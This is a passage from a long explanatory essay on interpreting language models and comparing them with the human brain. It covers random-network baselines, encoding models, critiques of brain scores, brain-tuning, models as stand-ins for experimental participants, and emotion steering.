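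Comparisons with random networks have confirmed some findings and undermined others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated an earlier study in which probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. The random network kept Pythia-160M's initial list of numbers for each token but had random layers after it. The initial lists alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, compared with about 38% after the random layers. Probes predicted location better from the trained layers than from the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was far too large to be chance. Much of the information about location was therefore present before the first layer, but the model had also learned to preserve or improve it.

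Heap and colleagues also found that the range of words a feature responds to does separate trained networks from random ones. This range widens in the later layers of a trained model, as one would expect if features there stand for more abstract properties, but stays at one or a few words in random networks. This supports the view that some features of trained models reflect learning, even though the usual scores can't show it.

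The most demanding test of an explanation is whether it predicts what a new intervention will do. Anthropic's researchers ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku when they swapped its Texas features for California features and replaced the addition feature in the list of references. A random network would not have given the answers their explanations predicted, and a probe could not have shown that the model uses these features.

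A successful prediction can still leave several explanations standing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who ablates B finds that A is enough to produce the right output, and one who ablates A finds the same about B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But the proposed circuits make different predictions if someone forces a unit to 1 while the input is 0:

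| Proposed circuit | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every column. The interventions to try are easy to identify in this example. In a large language model, the alternative routes may change with the prompt, and researchers don't yet have a general way to find the interventions that would distinguish them.

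## Do language models work like the brain, or only predict its activity?

Interventions can show which activations a language model uses, but not whether a brain does anything similar. Researchers usually compare the two by testing how well a model's activations predict brain recordings from people who heard or read the same text. In 2021, one model predicted the recordings so well that there seemed to be nothing left to explain. Since then, researchers have argued about whether such predictions succeed because brains and models process language in similar ways, or for simpler reasons, such as sentence length.

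### From a story to a brain score

Researchers make this comparison with an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a language model's activations. Jerry Tang's team also used one to reconstruct sentences from scans. *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (Oota, Çelik and colleagues, 2023) is a typical example. Six people read and listened to the same radio stories in an fMRI scanner, which recorded an image every two seconds. The researchers ran the text through models such as GPT-2 and saved the activations, 768 numbers per word in each layer. They combined the activations of words that fell within the same two seconds. Because the blood response is slow, they predicted each image from the activations of six successive intervals, or 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers.

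For each voxel, a regression finds the weights *w* that minimise:

Σ (*y*ₜ − *w* · *x*ₜ)² + λ(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²)

Here *y*ₜ is the voxel's response at time *t*, and *x*ₜ is the list of activations. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, which makes this method ridge regression. Oota and colleagues had only 3,737 images for fitting 4,608 weights, so without the penalty the regression could have matched the voxel's response to every image perfectly, including the noise. Researchers choose λ, which sets the size of the penalty, by trying several values on part of the training data.

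The regression then predicts the responses to text that was not used to fit it. The correlation *r* between predicted and actual responses is the voxel's brain score. The language model stays unchanged throughout.

Even a perfect model couldn't predict the noise in a recording, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the most that any model could predict. Oota and colleagues did this by predicting each person's responses from other people's. Another method is to play someone the same story several times. Suppose that two recordings of a voxel correlate at 0.36. The part of the signal that repeats then makes up 36% of the variance, and a model that predicted it perfectly would correlate with either recording at √0.36 = 0.6. The score is usually reported relative to this limit:

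normalised score = *r* / noise ceiling

A model with an *r* of 0.3 would reach 50% of a ceiling of 0.6. Measured by variance, it would explain 9% out of a possible 36%, or a quarter. If the ceiling is low, even a model that explains all of the explainable variance may miss most of the signal.

### The idea that brains predict the next word

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, did best, explaining 100% of the explainable variance in one set. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. The team took this as evidence that the brain, too, understands language partly by predicting what comes next.

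In 2022 Ariel Goldstein, Uri Hasson and colleagues recorded from electrodes in people listening to a podcast, and proposed more specifically that brains and language models share three computations. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises these as predicting a word before it arrives, registering how surprising it is when it does, and representing it in context.

Scores also rose as models grew. Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth found in 2023 that the correlation with fMRI responses increased by about 15% between models with 125 million and 30 billion weights. *Scale matters* found a similar rise in electrode recordings, using models with 82 million to 70 billion weights, but the scores levelled off after about 13 billion. One reviewer thought they might have declined. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* reports a plateau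 at only three billion weights. Larger models continue to get better at predicting text, so the score can't depend only on how well a model predicts the next word.

Antonello and Huth offered another explanation in 2024. To predict the next word, a model has to represent many properties of language, such as word meanings and grammar. Those properties would also help to predict brain activity even if the brain understands language without predicting the next word. In support, they pointed out that the layers that best predict the next word are not the ones that best predict brain activity. A model's middle layers usually predict brain activity best. *Scale matters* suggests that the representations there are the most general, and that later layers specialise in choosing the next word.

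### Neighbouring sentences and sentence length

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed all three sets of recordings from the 2021 study in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* In the main set, people had read 168 passages of three or four sentences, and the data contained one brain image per sentence. The original team had split the sentences at random into training and test data, so the training data often included neighbours of a test sentence from the same passage. Brain images recorded close together in time tend to be similar whatever the person is reading.

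To find out how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that recorded only which sentences were neighbours, and nothing about their words. With the random division, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did. They accounted for 81.5% of the variance GPT-2 XL explained in one of the set's two experiments and 62.7% in the other. When the team kept whole passages together, the ranking of the layers nearly reversed, and the middle layers scored highest instead of the first and last.

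The team then used this stricter division to test what else could explain the scores. GPT-2 XL now explained only 3–4% of the variance, before any correction for noise. They calculated how much of this a set of simple features could account for:

share accounted for = 1 − (variance explained by both − variance explained by simple features) / variance explained by the language model

For example, if the language model explains 4%, the simple features 3% and both together 4.5%, the simple features account for 1 − 1.5/4 = 62.5%. The actual results, as features were added, were:

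| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + meanings of the individual words | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + which sense of each word applies | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The table shows that little of the language model's score depended on combining words in context, which is what distinguishes a language model from a dictionary. This doesn't make the score meaningless, because word meanings, unlike length and position, are relevant to how a brain understands a sentence. For a version of GPT-2 XL with random weights, length and position alone accounted for 98.4% and 100%. The 2021 study had treated the good scores of untrained models as a sign that the transformer design itself resembles the brain.

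*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature Communications*, tested whether models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better. It compared 34 models that process words in context, keeping passages whole and choosing the best way of reading out each model's activations. The better next-word predictors did not predict brain activity significantly better in any of the three sets of recordings.

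The same problem affects the experiment in which Fedorenko's students altered sentences to find out whether grammar or word meaning matters more. They used the main set of recordings and divided it at random. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for over 80% of what grammatical features predicted in these recordings, and about 55% of what word meanings predicted. They conclude that the recordings are unsuitable for separating the effects of grammar and word meaning.

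Hadidi and colleagues limit their criticism to these three sets. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one divided the data at random. They also note that a feature that encodes only word position could partly track understanding, because in the set recorded with electrodes, activity at many sites rises from word to word as the meaning of the sentence builds up.

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who has worked on several encoding studies, reviewed an earlier draft. He called the criticism of random division "unequivocally correct" but warned against rejecting what is sound along with what is flawed (*Open reviews*, 2025). The three sets are small, and two use isolated sentences or short passages. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King found the link with next-word prediction in fMRI scans of 100 people and MEG recordings of 95, without dividing the data at random.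 The link therefore seems to exist in some recordings, but Antonello and Huth's alternative explanation also applies to those.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a much higher standard. A model had to beat several controls, such as random features that change as slowly as the real ones. Its pattern of scores across the brain had to resemble the pattern found when one person's brain activity is used to predict another's. Removing a particular kind of information from the model had to affect its predictions of the matching brain responses, and its score had to come reasonably close to the noise ceiling. None of the 146 comparisons passed any of these tests.

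This result is weaker than it sounds. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the first test had a positive correlation with brain activity, so most of Jia's encoding models predicted it poorly. Other researchers have made much better predictions of brain recordings from people listening to a podcast. When Jia used one brain in place of the language model, the brain passed the test of similar patterns in one set of recordings but failed it in the podcast recordings. The test may therefore be too strict, or the data too noisy for it.

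### A text model that predicts the auditory cortex

Even models trained only on written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. Toneva's explanation is that longer written words in English usually contain more sounds, so a text model that represents something about word length can predict the auditory cortex's response to those sounds. Her group tested this by disrupting a text model's information about word length, and she writes that the model's ability to predict the auditory cortex "immediately vanished".

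Oota and colleagues, who include Toneva, published a detailed experiment of this kind. They predicted each activation from simple properties of the text, such as the number of letters and words in each two-second interval, and subtracted the prediction:

remaining activations = original activations − part predictable from the simple properties

They then fitted the encoding models again. The text models had predicted the early auditory areas very well while people listened to the stories, but almost all of this success was due to the simple properties. In later language areas, which respond to both written and spoken language, the text models kept most of their score. For example, removing information about the number of letters from BERT lowered its score there by no more than 20%.

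Speech models, which learn from recorded sound, showed the opposite pattern. After the researchers removed a long list of simple speech properties, these models still predicted the auditory areas well, but their scores in the later language areas fell to chance. Before the removal, both kinds of model had seemed to match the language areas, but only the text models did so for reasons that might involve meaning.

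The method removes only what a weighted sum can predict, so some information about word length may remain in the activations. That hardly affects the conclusion, because the encoding model also uses a weighted sum. A bigger limitation is that researchers must think of the right property to remove. Toneva's group recognised the problem because neuroscientists already knew what the auditory cortex does, and she warns that similar correlations will be harder to notice in brain areas that are less well understood.

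### Evidence for a real similarity

The results of several recent controls are hard to explain by word counts or sentence position. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the similarity between activations and fMRI responses persists with different measures and far fewer dimensions, but only in models trained on human language. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares five models trained on simple stories with 20 trained on computer code, and attributes the brain-like organisation of activations to natural language rather than to abstract structure in general.

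Another control compares how well models predict activity in the two halves of the brain, since most people rely more on the left half for language. Early encoding models predicted both halves about equally well, which raised doubts that they captured language processing. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* reports that models come to predict the left half better as they acquire formal competence in language, such as command of grammar. If the predictions relied only on a count of words, there would be no reason for this advantage to develop along with grammar.

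Lepori (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, asked which part of a model's activations produces the match. Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences in a powerful 7-tesla scanner. Lepori split the models' activations into sparse features and found that the most general ones explained brain responses best, not quirks of a particular model. In frontal language areas, however, a single number did relatively well without any of these features. The number was surprisal, which is high when a word is improbable in its context:

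surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

A brain and a model might also process language in the same order. Goldstein and colleagues tested this with their podcast recordings. In part of the left frontal lobe, the model's earlier layers best predicted activity soon after a word began, and its later layers best predicted activity a little later. This result is more informative than a single prediction score because it compares the order of steps in the two systems. But in *Scale matters*, the order of layers matched the order of brain areas in the small model but not in the larger ones, even though the larger ones predicted brain activity better.

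Researchers also cannot easily say what a correct match between a language model and the brain would look like. In vision research, scientists knew roughly which brain areas process an image first, so they could check whether a network's layers followed the same order. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that nobody knows the stages of language processing well enough to distinguish a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

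A flexible regression makes this harder still, because it can produce useful predictions from many different models. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested the usual fitting procedure on 20 vision models. They generated artificial human judgements from one model, then checked whether the procedure would identify that model as the best match. It sometimes chose a different model, even though the correct one was among the candidates. The model with the highest brain score may therefore not be the one that works most like a brain.

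### Sentences chosen by a model

Schrimpf told Quanta Magazine (*How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain*, 2025) that simplified models may never explain the brain perfectly, but he is more interested in how useful they already are. One way to test their usefulness is to use an encoding model to select the sentences people read, instead of testing it only on sentences an experimenter picked.

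In a 2024 study by Greta Tuckute, Fedorenko and colleagues, five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner, and the team trained an encoding model based on GPT-2 XL to predict the average response of their language areas. They then used the model to search about 1.8 million sentences for ones that should produce especially strong or weak responses. In new participants, the chosen sentences drove or suppressed activity in the language areas as predicted. Plain sentences such as "We were sitting on the couch" produced little activity, while odd ones such as "Buy sell signals remains a particular" produced a lot.

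This is a harder test than predicting held-out parts of the same story, because the sentences were extreme cases, the participants were new, and the order of sentences in a passage could not help the model. The team could also raise or lower a brain network's activity without surgery, but they controlled only its overall level, not what the person was thinking.

The result could still occur without a shared mechanism. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the response depended mainly on surprisal and how well-formed the sentence was. Any system that estimated these two properties accurately might have chosen similar sentences. The experiment gives good evidence that language areas respond more strongly to unexpected sentences, but it doesn't show that they calculate the probability of the next word as GPT-2 does.

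### Training a model on brain recordings

In brain-tuning, researchers change a language model's weights to make it predict brain activity better, whereas an encoding model leaves those weights unchanged. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, tried this with three speech models, because such models had failed to capture meaning in Oota and colleagues' experiment. They used fMRI scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They gave each model an extra layer that turns its activations into predicted voxel responses, then trained the model and the layer together to reduce the squared error. They kept one story back for testing.

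Brain-tuning raised the scores of two of the models, Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, by about 30% in the later language areas. It did not significantly raise the score of the third, OpenAI's Whisper, there, or any model's score in the auditory cortex. In all three models, the scores in the language areas depended less on simple properties of speech after brain-tuning. The models also did better at most of the speech tasks tested, such as recognising words, but did not consistently improve at recognising emotions. Training on scans that did not match the stories lowered the brain scores, so extra training alone can't explain the gains.

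A model trained to predict brain activity should get better at it, so results with new people and new stories are more informative. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained a speech model on scans of three people at once. For people whose scans were not used in training, the model needed only about a fifth as much data to match the original model's best score. With all the data, its score was up to 50% higher. The score also improved for 16 people from a different study who had heard a different story.

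Brain-tuning may also bring the order of a speech model's processing closer to the brain's. Moussa and Toneva (2025) report in *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* that ordinary speech models represent meaning best in their middle layers and poorly in their last ones. After brain-tuning, the early layers still represented sound, and the late layers were best at complex tasks.

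It is less clear that a model learns anything from brain recordings that it couldn't learn elsewhere. Moussa and Toneva also trained a speech model to imitate the activations of Llama 2, a text model from Meta. On two speech tasks, the brain-tuned model needed a large amount of brain data to match the model trained on Llama 2. For these tasks, the brain data may have been mainly a noisy source of information about word meanings, which a text model provides more efficiently. However, training on Llama 2's activations did not produce the same steady gains in brain prediction as training on brain data.

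Text models, which already represent meaning well, have benefited less from training on brain data. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained such models to make the relations between their activations more like those between brain responses. Their alignment score rose from 0.095 to about 0.34, but training towards similar targets without the brain's information raised it to 0.31. Models trained on targets of this kind reached 83–92% of the brain-trained models' score. The brain-trained models did no better on a grammar test than models trained only on text.

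*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reversed the procedure by training language models to predict brain activity badly. The models became worse at language, especially at word meaning and syntax, so the information that predicts brain responses is largely information the models need for language. A match based only on sentence length would not explain this loss. But a brain and a model could both need to represent what a word means and still work it out in different ways.

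## When does a finding in a model tell us about people?

A brain and a model may process language differently, and whether this matters depends on what researchers use the model for. A model can show that something is possible, for example that a learner can pick up a rule of grammar from text alone. It doesn't have to resemble a person for this, as long as nobody has built the rule in or given the model help that children lack. Researchers can also use a model to generate hypotheses, which they then test on people. A closer resemblance makes the hypotheses more likely to be right, but the test is valid either way. Resemblance matters most when researchers collect answers from a model instead of from people. The model then has to match people in the respect the researchers are studying, including in cases that nobody has checked.

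### Rules that a learner can get from text

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that children hear too little to learn certain rules of grammar from examples. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, they trained small transformers on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what children hear by the age of five. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. They removed every sentence that directly demonstrated one of four rules, such as "Is the girl who is singing happy?", which shows that speakers form the question by moving the main "is" rather than the first one.

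The team then gave the models pairs of sentences and checked whether they found the grammatical one more probable. Guessing would give 50%. For comparison, they tested a simple statistical model that predicts each word from the four before it. These are the results after 50 million words:

| Rule | An error it excludes | Transformer | Four-word model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming questions | Is the girl who singing is happy? | 53.8% | 56.9% |
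| Limits on moving question words | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 72.2% | 61.4% |
| Reference of "himself" and "herself" | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 65.1% | 43.1% |
| Shortening "want to" | Who do you wanna laugh? | 84.9% | 74.6% |

The evidence is good for the second and third rules, where the transformer did clearly better than a model based only on short strings of words. It is weak for questions, the most famous of the four, and doubling the amount of text did not help. Children usually master the question rule between the ages of three and five. Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible way to acquire such rules, but that children learn them more efficiently than these models.

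A model can also share a preference with people but show it most strongly in different cases. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". In 2014 Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger taught people an invented language using phrases with only one modifier per noun. When the participants had to combine modifiers, they preferred to put the adjective nearest the noun, although they had seen no examples of such combinations. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, removed all phrases with several modifiers from a sample of Wikipedia and trained models on the rest. The models still preferred the human order in 70–76% of test phrases. But their preference was strongest for phrases like "these two dogs", whereas people's is typically strongest for phrases like "these fluffy dogs". A general learner can therefore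 acquire the preference, but people may acquire it for other reasons.

### Hypotheses from models, tested on people

Machine-learning researchers had found that transformers tend to memorise answers when a few training examples recur often, and to infer a rule when the examples are varied. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, tested whether this is also true of people. Participants saw one picture surrounded by a ring of pictures and numbers, and had to choose a number from 0 to 9. The right number was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Nobody told them this, so they could either discover the rule or memorise a number for each picture. Later trials showed which they had done:

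| Training examples | Learner | Applied the rule to new pictures | Recalled memorised numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Transformers | nearly 100% | about 10% (chance) |
| Varied | People | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Mostly repeated | Transformers | about 10% (chance) | nearly 100% |
| Mostly repeated | People | 17.0% | 97.4% |

The match is striking, and a second group of participants gave the same results. But people also learned better when the varied examples came first, while transformers did not. A researcher who had studied only the networks would have wrongly concluded that the order of the examples doesn't matter to people. The networks were tiny, with two attention heads in total, so the experiment tests the transformer design and not large language models.

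Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, got their hypothesis from 41 open language models. In their stories, someone moves an object, sometimes while its owner is away. The models were more likely to name the old place after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The team found the same tendency in answers from 613 people, and its size fell within the range of the models. But whether John had seen the move affected people's answers more than those of any model. The statistics of language might explain the effect of the wording, but they don't fully explain how people keep track of what John knows. The team had already published the human answers in 2023, so a new experiment would be a stronger test. GPT-4 matched people on most such tasks in 2024, so the gap between people and models may not exist in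 larger models.

Many hypotheses derived from models are never tested in people. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) derives two predictions about how children who hear a new verb in a sentence like "give me the ball" come to use it in one like "give the ball to me". It outlines experiments with children but doesn't report any, so the predictions are still only findings about models.

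### Models in place of participants

Language models are attractive stand-ins for human participants because recruiting people is slow and expensive. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a large 2025 test in which Cui and colleagues repeated dozens of published psychology experiments with language models. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, in which one change shifts people's answers, but only 46–63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one change depends on another. They also tended to exaggerate effects, and often produced significant ones where the original studies had found none. A researcher who used only the models would therefore have trouble telling when a hypothesis is wrong.

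How closely a model has to match people depends on the question. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) distinguishes between matching people's answers and matching the effect of an experiment on them. Suppose that people rate their support for a policy at 4.0 on average, or 4.5 after reading an argument for it:

| | Without the argument | With the argument | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
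| People | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Model A | 5.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 |
| Model B | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |

Model A would be useless for an opinion poll but would correctly predict the argument's effect, and the reverse would be true of Model B. Psychologists already rely on this distinction when they experiment on students or online volunteers, whose opinions may be unusual but who often respond to an experiment much as other people do. Decades of comparisons support that practice, but language models don't yet have a comparable record. A cautious compromise is to combine a model's predictions with data from a small human sample, and to give the predictions only as much weight as the model's past accuracy justifies.

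Researchers also have to choose a model, a prompt and a way of describing the simulated participants. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that these choices could produce another unreliable literature. The 70 teams analysed the same brain scans differently, but with simulated participants the researcher's choices also affect the data.

### What differs between models and people

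Several differences can undermine a comparison, and each threatens some conclusions more than others:

| Difference | What it can affect |
|---|---|
| Models read far more text, most of it written | Claims about what children can learn, and the use of spoken or rare forms |
| Models have no body | Word meanings that depend on sensation, movement or needs |
| Models have no childhood | The order in which abilities appear, and the role of other people in learning |
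| Attention gives access to all earlier words | Forgetting, reading times and errors caused by limited memory |
| Transformers have few recurrent loops | Thoughts that last without new input, and the timing of mental steps |
| Developers train models to act as assistants | Opinions, caution, and answers about themselves |

The kind of text a model is trained on can matter as much as the amount. Yang and colleagues' models scored 85% on "wanna" after training on 50 million words of mostly spoken language, but 51% after training on the same amount of Wikipedia, where the word hardly occurs. A linguist who tested only the Wikipedia model might blame its design for a low score caused by its training text.

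The evidence on whether having a body helps in learning language is mixed. *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, an essay by an AI researcher, describes an experiment in which artificial agents learned instructions while moving around a simulated three-dimensional world. They understood new combinations of words much better than agents that had learned from still images. But the essay says there is little evidence from controlled experiments that such experience improves language models on purely verbal tasks. Blind children learn to speak without seeing what words refer to, though they can touch things and talk to people.

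Making a model more like a person in one respect can make it less so in another. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that when a transformer's memory of earlier words faded, it learned language better but became worse at predicting people's reading times. Yang and colleagues, and Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, also trained recurrent networks, which pass a running summary from each step to the next. In the experiment with the ring of pictures, these networks did not learn to apply the rule to new pictures, while transformers and people did. Recurrent networks have loops, as the brain does, though much simpler ones, yet in this experiment they behaved less like people than transformers did.

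Assistant training seems to matter for some tasks and not others. Trott and colleagues found that it did not significantly affect how accurately models judged John's beliefs. But it may explain why GPT-4 avoided saying whether a guest in a story knew about the new curtains, since developers often train assistants not to claim more than they know.

### A comparison in four stages

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, propose four stages for deciding whether a model that behaves like people also helps to explain them. Their example is Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people see a grid of shapes with one missing and have to work out the pattern. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues turned such problems into grids of digits, and found that language models solved them about as well as people. A simple grid might look like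 this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | ? |

The first stage is to adapt the task without losing what makes it informative. The digits keep the relations between the items, so the correct answer is still the item that continues the pattern, here 7. But a person looking at shapes must first notice that size or colour matters, while the model is given the relevant features as digits. Success therefore supports a claim about reasoning with relations, but is little evidence of an ability to find them in a picture.

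In the second stage, researchers state a linking hypothesis, which specifies what in the model corresponds to what in people. Shah and colleagues discuss four:

| What researchers measure in the model | What it stands for in people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The answer it gives to the same instructions | The chosen answer | Depends on wording and format |
| Surprisal of the right answer | Difficulty or response time | Larger models don't always predict people better |
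| Similarity between activations | How people relate the items | Depends on the layer and the measure |
| Length of its written reasoning | Response time or effort | The text may not reflect how the model got its answer |

A model may match people on one of these measures and not on another. For example, it might choose 7 as often as people do but write more on problems that people find easy. Shah and colleagues therefore treat a match as a property of a model together with a linking hypothesis.

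The third stage compares the results with human data. An equal average score is weak evidence, because people and models might fail on different problems. Psychologists usually design an experiment around a few conditions where rival theories predict different results, and a model can do well overall but fail in those conditions. For the matrices, researchers should check whether errors increase as a problem combines more rules, and whether people and models choose the same wrong answers.

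The fourth stage is to compare different models, or altered versions of one model. A single successful model shows at most that such behaviour is possible. To find out what the behaviour depends on, researchers have to change the model's size, training or design, or disable parts of it. Xiaoyang Hu and colleagues began this work for the matrices by varying the models, the prompts and how the problems were written. If every language model succeeded except those without a certain kind of attention head, that would suggest that a transformer needs such heads for the task. Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether people do the task in the same way.

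### Models as laboratory organisms

Shah and colleagues start with a theory and ask whether a model supports it. Toneva points out that nobody built language models to express a theory of the mind. In a conventional computational model, researchers specify the mechanism they believe in and test whether it fits the data. Nobody chose the mechanisms in a trained language model, much as nobody chose those in a mouse or a fruit fly. Toneva therefore proposes treating the language model as a model organism. Researchers would first find out what it does, then disturb a mechanism and see whether the model's match with the brain changes, as her group did with word length. They could also study the mechanisms inside brain-tuned models and use what they find as hypotheses about the brain.

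The comparison with animals is weak in one respect, because a language model shares no ancestry with people, although it learns from text that people wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that biologists think of model organisms as experimental tools, while philosophers ask what justifies choosing one organism to represent another. Common ancestry is part of the justification for mice. Mice and people inherited many of the same genes and cell types, so a mechanism found in one is a reasonable guess about the other. Training a language model on brain recordings might partly make up for the lack of shared ancestry, but it rewards the model for predicting the recordings, whatever mechanism it uses.

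### Two clocks with the same face

The central objection in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) is that very different mechanisms can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realizability. The paper gives the example of two clocks that look identical and always show the same time, though one contains cogs and the other a microchip. Opening one won't show you how the other works.

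Guest and Martin think that much research comparing brains and networks relies on an invalid argument:

1. If a model does what people do, it will match human data.
2. This model matches human data.
3. Therefore, this model does what people do.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model might match human data for some reason other than doing what people do. Researchers could make the argument valid by reversing its first statement to "any model that matches human data does what people do." But that would mean a model that clearly doesn't do what people do can't match the data, which researchers don't accept either. When tiny changes to a photograph make a vision network mistake a panda for a gibbon, researchers usually conclude that the network needs improvement and keep citing its matches with the brain. Guest and Martin think researchers count a model's successes as evidence for it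 but give its failures little weight.

Models that predict people's answers well can arrive at their predictions in different ways. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) compared several language models on sentences such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", which people complete with "hive" or "swarm". All the models' predictions correlated well with people's answers, but the predictions developed very differently from layer to layer and relied on starkly different representations. At most one of these processes can match the human one in detail. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite models that accurately predicted the paths of planets without learning Newton's laws.

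Iris van Rooij and Guest go further in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, where Guest compares language models to tide tables, which sailors used long before anyone understood the tides. Van Rooij calls the models "a decoy" and says that no amount of training will bring AI systems close to human cognition. Her claim rests on a mathematical argument by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that learning to behave like a person from examples would take an infeasible amount of computation. Michael Guerzhoy replied in 2024 that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data and doesn't account for the fact that real learning systems suit some problems better than others. The comparison with tide tables doesn't depend on the proof, so it stands even if Guerzhoy is right. Van Rooij and Guest's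 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, still recommends that psychologists use computation to study what models of human cognition can and cannot do.

The objection is weakest against proofs of possibility, which don't assume a shared mechanism. For other uses, one answer is that scientists rarely need certainty. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model uses the same procedure as people, and that such a model would match the data 90% of the time. If models with other procedures would match 60% of the time, a match raises the chance to only 14%. If they would match 10% of the time, it raises the chance to 50%. This calculation uses the first statement in the direction that Guest and Martin accept. It also shows why Shah and colleagues emphasise conditions for which rival theories make different predictions, since a match that almost any competent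 system would produce is very weak evidence of a shared procedure.

A finding in a model can also suggest what to look for in people, just as one clock can suggest what to look for in another. A mechanical clock counts the swings of a pendulum or balance wheel, and a digital one counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal. Someone who had opened only the mechanical clock might guess that the digital one also counts something regular, and would be right. Hu and colleagues include what stays the same across different implementations among the questions that neuroscientists learned to ask separately. But nobody could confirm the guess about the digital clock without opening it, and confirming a guess about people requires recordings, lesions and new experiments.

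*What cognitive science can learn from AI* directs the criticism at psychologists' own models, which usually perform one small task that the researcher may have designed with the solution in mind. People handle thousands of tasks, and the best procedure for all of them may differ from the best one for each. The essay recommends pairing simple theories with large models and using interventions to check whether the model carries out the theory's steps. One reader objected that even the simplest experiment already tests a system that can do many things, because participants bring a lifetime of varied experience to it. The recommended check can also mislead, because a sufficiently flexible version of it can find a theory's steps in a random network.

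### From human emotions to language models

The same objection applies when researchers apply concepts from human psychology to models. Emotion is a good example because models write about it fluently. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found directions for emotions in language models' activations, and these directions were consistent across layers, collections of text and languages. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) selected sparse features that matched the way people relate emotions to each other. The more strongly the researchers steered with these features, the higher the output scored for the intended emotion.

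Steering mainly shows that these directions can change the tone of a text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed a model's activations towards joy or anger, and three blinded raters all recognised the difference. The model still wrote fluently when steered towards joy, but produced garbled profanity when steered towards anger. Angry people can usually still form sentences, so steering towards anger probably pushed the model outside its normal range as well as making it sound angry.

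The sizes of such effects are also hard to compare. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in all nine models tested. With similar amounts of steering, the activation for the target emotion rose by 17 in one case and by 7,591 in another. Much of this variation came from differences in how the models' activations are distributed, so it doesn't mean one model represents emotions hundreds of times more strongly.

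None of this shows that a model has a mood. A model has to represent grief to continue a story about a grieving widow, just as a cheerful novelist would. The direction for grief could stand for the widow's feelings, the tone of the passage or the reader's likely reaction. A person's mood, by contrast, is a state that outlasts its cause and affects how they judge unrelated things. In 2010 Justin Feinstein and colleagues showed sad films to five patients with severe amnesia, who stayed sad after they had forgotten most of what they had seen.

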